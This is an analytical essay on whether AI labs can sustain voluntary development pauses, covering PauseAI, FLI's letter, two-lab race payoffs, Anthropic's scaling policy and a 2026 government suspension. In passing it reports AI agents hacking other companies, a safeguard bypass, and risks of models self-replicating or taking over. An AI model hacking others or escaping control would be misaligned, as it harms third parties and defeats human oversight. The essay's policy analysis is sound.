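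PauseAI thinks that companies respond to public opinion as well as law. In its piece on feasibility, it writes that public opinion can force them to regulate themselves, because a bad reputation drives away customers, investors and staff. It considers laws the better method but gives reputation as a reason for protesting outside labs. A company that paused under such pressure would still be pausing voluntarily, since no law would compel it. PauseAI therefore assumes in its strategy that voluntary restraint is possible, even if it doesn't want to rely on it.

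PauseAI's requests of May 2023 are harder to reconcile with its argument that governments must impose the pause. It asked Microsoft and OpenAI to support "a pause on giant AI experiments", a phrase that echoed the title of FLI's letter, which had asked the labs themselves to stop. Either company could reasonably have taken this as a request to stop, which the Brussels press release said companies would not do. By October PauseAI had removed the ambiguity by asking for support "in principle" and saying it understood the companies were in a race.

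Supporting a pause in principle doesn't require a company to change anything, though. At the London march, PauseAI pointed out that Demis Hassabis had already said he would back a pause in principle, and Google has continued to train frontier models. PauseAI can reply that a company that wants to stop but can't risk doing so alone would behave this way, but so would a company that merely wanted to look responsible.

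Some PauseAI members joined a march in San Francisco in March 2026 that asked for more. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported that nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, calling for all the leading labs to pause at the same time. The organizers also wanted each company to commit publicly to pausing if the risks became too great. A company that promised to stop whenever its rivals did might have to keep that promise, because the rivals might agree to stop too.

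## Whether the labs' conduct shows that voluntary pauses fail

On the pause letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the AI companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. Like many people, he concluded that the companies had shown "beyond all doubt" that they cared most about speed and their own competitive advantage, and that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside".

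The argument is that the labs kept going after FLI asked them to stop because they were competing with each other, so voluntary pauses fail and only a mandated pause can work. The labs did keep going, in the sense that there was no coordinated pause, since Google was training Gemini during the six months. It is harder to show why they kept going, and harder still to show from one refusal that all voluntary pauses fail.

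### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose whether to pause or race. The invented numbers below show what one lab gets from each choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

If its rival pauses, a lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If its rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both labs race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by pausing together. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each lab gains by breaking it.

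Suppose the lone racer's payoff is 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a lab that builds a very powerful AI might lose control of it. A lab that expects its rival to pause now prefers to pause too, since 3 is more than 2, but a lab that expects its rival to race will still race. A coordinated pause can therefore hold only if each lab is confident enough that the other will pause. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so pausing is better when p is above one half.

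A government can change the original game by punishing labs that race. Pausing is better whatever the rival does if the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is above 1. A racing lab then gets less than 3 when its rival pauses and less than 0 when its rival races. But if inspectors catch only one offender in four, the penalty itself has to be above 4, which is more than the whole prize. Penalties can also make up for missing trust. If the lone racer's payoff is 2, an expected penalty of half a point lowers the trust each lab needs from one half to one quarter.

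Real labs face this choice repeatedly, which could make a pause easier to sustain. With the original payoffs, if each lab pauses until the other races and then races for good, a lab that breaks the pause gains one point immediately and loses two in every later round. It therefore expects to lose more than it gains if the chance of each further round is above one third. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, argues that this can't work for superintelligence, because whoever gets far enough ahead ends the game and nobody is left to punish them. The essay adds that nobody could reliably detect cheating, because forbidden research can look just like safety work.

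A commenter replied that the AI itself might win, in which case whoever cheated would lose along with everyone else. That risk lowers the payoff of racing alone. The essayist agreed that it makes the prize uncertain, but still thought rivals couldn't check what each other's computers were doing.

### Competition or disagreement

FLI hoped that trust between the labs would be enough for them to pause, and that a joint public commitment would create that trust. PauseAI's argument in the Brussels press release fits the original payoffs, in which labs gain by racing whatever their rivals do. The ban it wants would penalize racing.

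Yudkowsky thinks a lab that raced ahead alone would kill its own people along with everyone else, so labs that agreed with him would have a strong reason to stop together. But labs act on the payoffs they believe in, and he thinks their founders can't see the danger, so he expects them to race as if winning would benefit them.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) that many of the corporate leaders he had spoken to seemed privately to favour a pause, but that competition had caught them in a "race to the bottom". This is second-hand evidence of what the labs wanted, and he named nobody. Even if he was right, the labs could have been playing either game, because in both games two labs would rather pause together than race together, and a lab that pauses alone does worst. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were confident that its rivals would stop. No lab had grounds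 for that confidence in 2023, so we can't infer from their conduct which game they were playing.

The labs may also not have wanted a joint pause. Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance, and he objected to a pause set by the calendar. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the lab Inflection AI, told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had damaged their standing with AI developers. If a lab values a joint pause at half a point, it prefers a joint race and will refuse to pause even if every rival signs. A government could still make it stop, but if racing alone is still worth 4 points, the expected penalty would have to be above 3.5 instead of 1. The government would also be overruling the labs, whereas Yudkowsky had proposed rescuing them from a trap.

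Labs have a reason to present a commercial decision as a disagreement about safety, so Altman's and Hoffman's objections don't rule out competition as a motive. Aguirre allowed for both explanations in Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), calling the companies "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down. A year after the letter, he wrote as if they were simply unwilling, but his evidence, continued spending and lobbying against regulation, fits either explanation.

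### How much one letter can show

The organisers hadn't expected the labs to comply. Tegmark told The Guardian that competition was already too intense for them to pause, but he considered the letter a success because it had made alarm about AI respectable. He pointed to the Senate hearings and Britain's coming summit. Aguirre told Axios he was "pretty hopeful" that the summit could help slow AI down, but said the White House's voluntary commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

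Campaigners who have just lost have a motive to redefine success, and Axios noticed that Aguirre had reframed his goal. But if the campaigners really did expect the labs to refuse, the refusal is weak evidence that voluntary pauses never work, because someone who thinks they work only after long preparation would also have predicted it.

The letter's proposal was also an odd test of voluntary pauses. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, reports that the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the labs needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would have achieved nothing. In one way, this makes the labs look worse. Altman said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, so the company would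 have given up little by promising not to, but he still didn't promise.

The labs had not agreed to pause, so they broke no agreement. PauseAI can fairly answer that a voluntary pause also fails when nobody agrees to it, and that this is the failure that matters to anyone who wants a pause soon. But FLI made its request in an open letter and offered the labs no way to check on each other. We can infer little from the letter's failure about what the labs would do if somebody negotiated terms and sent in inspectors.

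Some campaigners still want to try a voluntary pause. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of pause protests, whose plan begins with company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause. The United States and China would then agree to one, followed by the rest of the world.

### Rivalry between governments

Even if voluntary pauses always failed, mandated ones might fail too, because no authority stands above the great powers. Unless states are ready to enforce a treaty by force, as Yudkowsky proposed, the treaty is also a coordinated pause and needs the same trust as a voluntary one.

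Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, doubts that they can build it. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that each country would have to slow down without knowing whether its rival had. Inspectors can examine the centrifuges in a nuclear programme, he writes, but can't inspect an AI model that way. He also points out that within a year of the United States restricting China's access to advanced chips, a Chinese manufacturer was making the kind of chips the controls were meant to block.

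The chip controls are a poor test of a treaty because one side imposed them on China without its agreement. In the debate that *Pause For Thought* describes, David Manheim, who favoured a moratorium, gave better comparisons. Countries had successfully banned ozone-destroying chemicals, and arms treaties had limited some weapons. But he came away thinking that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued. None of those agreements required a country to give up a technology that it expected to decide its place in the world.

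### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was a better test of voluntary restraint than the pause letter. Anthropic (2023) published it on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause FLI had called for would have ended. In it, Anthropic committed to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind.

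The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its current models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people build biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic would test for this at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It promised to pause training if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

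Anthropic wrote in the 2023 text that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. It foresaw loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

That October, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that such policies were a better form of pause. He wrote that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and so should campaign for labs to adopt that condition. He also argued that labs would find it easier to give up possible future profits than present ones. He wanted governments to make the policies compulsory, and thought they could force the remaining labs to follow once most had signed up.

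Paul Christiano, who had helped develop responsible scaling policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. Aguirre objected to the whole approach. He wrote that even the careful companies kept experimenting until their systems were plainly dangerous and only then considered a pause, which he compared to braking with the front wheels already over a cliff. Yudkowsky had similarly warned that a lab might cross the critical line without noticing.

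Anthropic's later experience partly bears them out. When explaining why it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models had come close to the thresholds but that it often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic said that when it was unsure, it had put the safeguards in place anyway.

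Anthropic had also been loosening the policy for some time. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for level 4 before training any model at level 3, but it dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first turned on its level 3 safeguards. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required a pause in training if security wasn't ready. But a footnote said the company might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk.

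In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now recommends safeguards for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

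Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If it is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay until it can contain the risk or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It has not promised to delay in a close race with one careless rival, the situation campaigners worry about most. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

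Anthropic's promise about competitors is close to what a lab would do in the two-lab example with the lower prize, where it holds back if it trusts the other lab to do the same. But Anthropic's condition for trust is very strict, because a single careless competitor would release it from the promise.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. One reader answered that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had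 called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The 2023 emergency clause was also much narrower than the warning Karnofsky described.

This is stronger evidence for PauseAI's position than anything the labs did in 2023. A company that took the danger seriously had promised to pause, then withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, giving competition as a main reason. But the company had only promised to pause alone, so the withdrawal supports the view that unilateral pauses don't last, which FLI already accepted, and doesn't show whether a joint pause would last.

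The policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against weapons research, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish such frameworks. This is part of what Hubinger had hoped for, but a requirement to publish a framework does not oblige a company to stop development.

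### What lab leaders now say

Other statements from the labs, including Hassabis's support for a pause in principle and Amodei's 2026 call to slow the pace, are harder to use as evidence. A leader can sincerely favour a joint slowdown and still race whenever a rival slows down, so these remarks don't show which of the two games the labs are in. Amodei's remarks also suggest that disagreement is still part of the explanation, since he rejects the outright pause PauseAI wants.

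OpenAI began a partial pause in 2026 after its AI agents had hacked other companies. The pause was voluntary and unilateral, so it is false that labs never pause by choice.

### A suspension by government order

In June 2026 the United States government showed how quickly it could restrain a lab. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and it did so that night. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

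Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company thought the flaw was minor and the order unjustified, but it complied. According to a notice from Anthropic quoted by Willison (2026), the department lifted the controls at the end of June. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers began to regain access to Fable on 1 July.

The order restricted access to finished models. It may have hindered some research by shutting out foreign staff, but neither Anthropic's statement nor Fortune's report (2026) mentions any limit on training. Anthropic could have obeyed the order fully and kept training a more powerful successor. FLI had instead asked for a pause in training that left existing products alone.

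The episode supports PauseAI's belief that companies will obey a government when they wouldn't act by choice. It also shows that a mandate doesn't necessarily solve the collective action problem. The government stopped only Anthropic, although Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. For those three weeks, Anthropic was in the same position as a lab that pauses alone while its rivals carry on.
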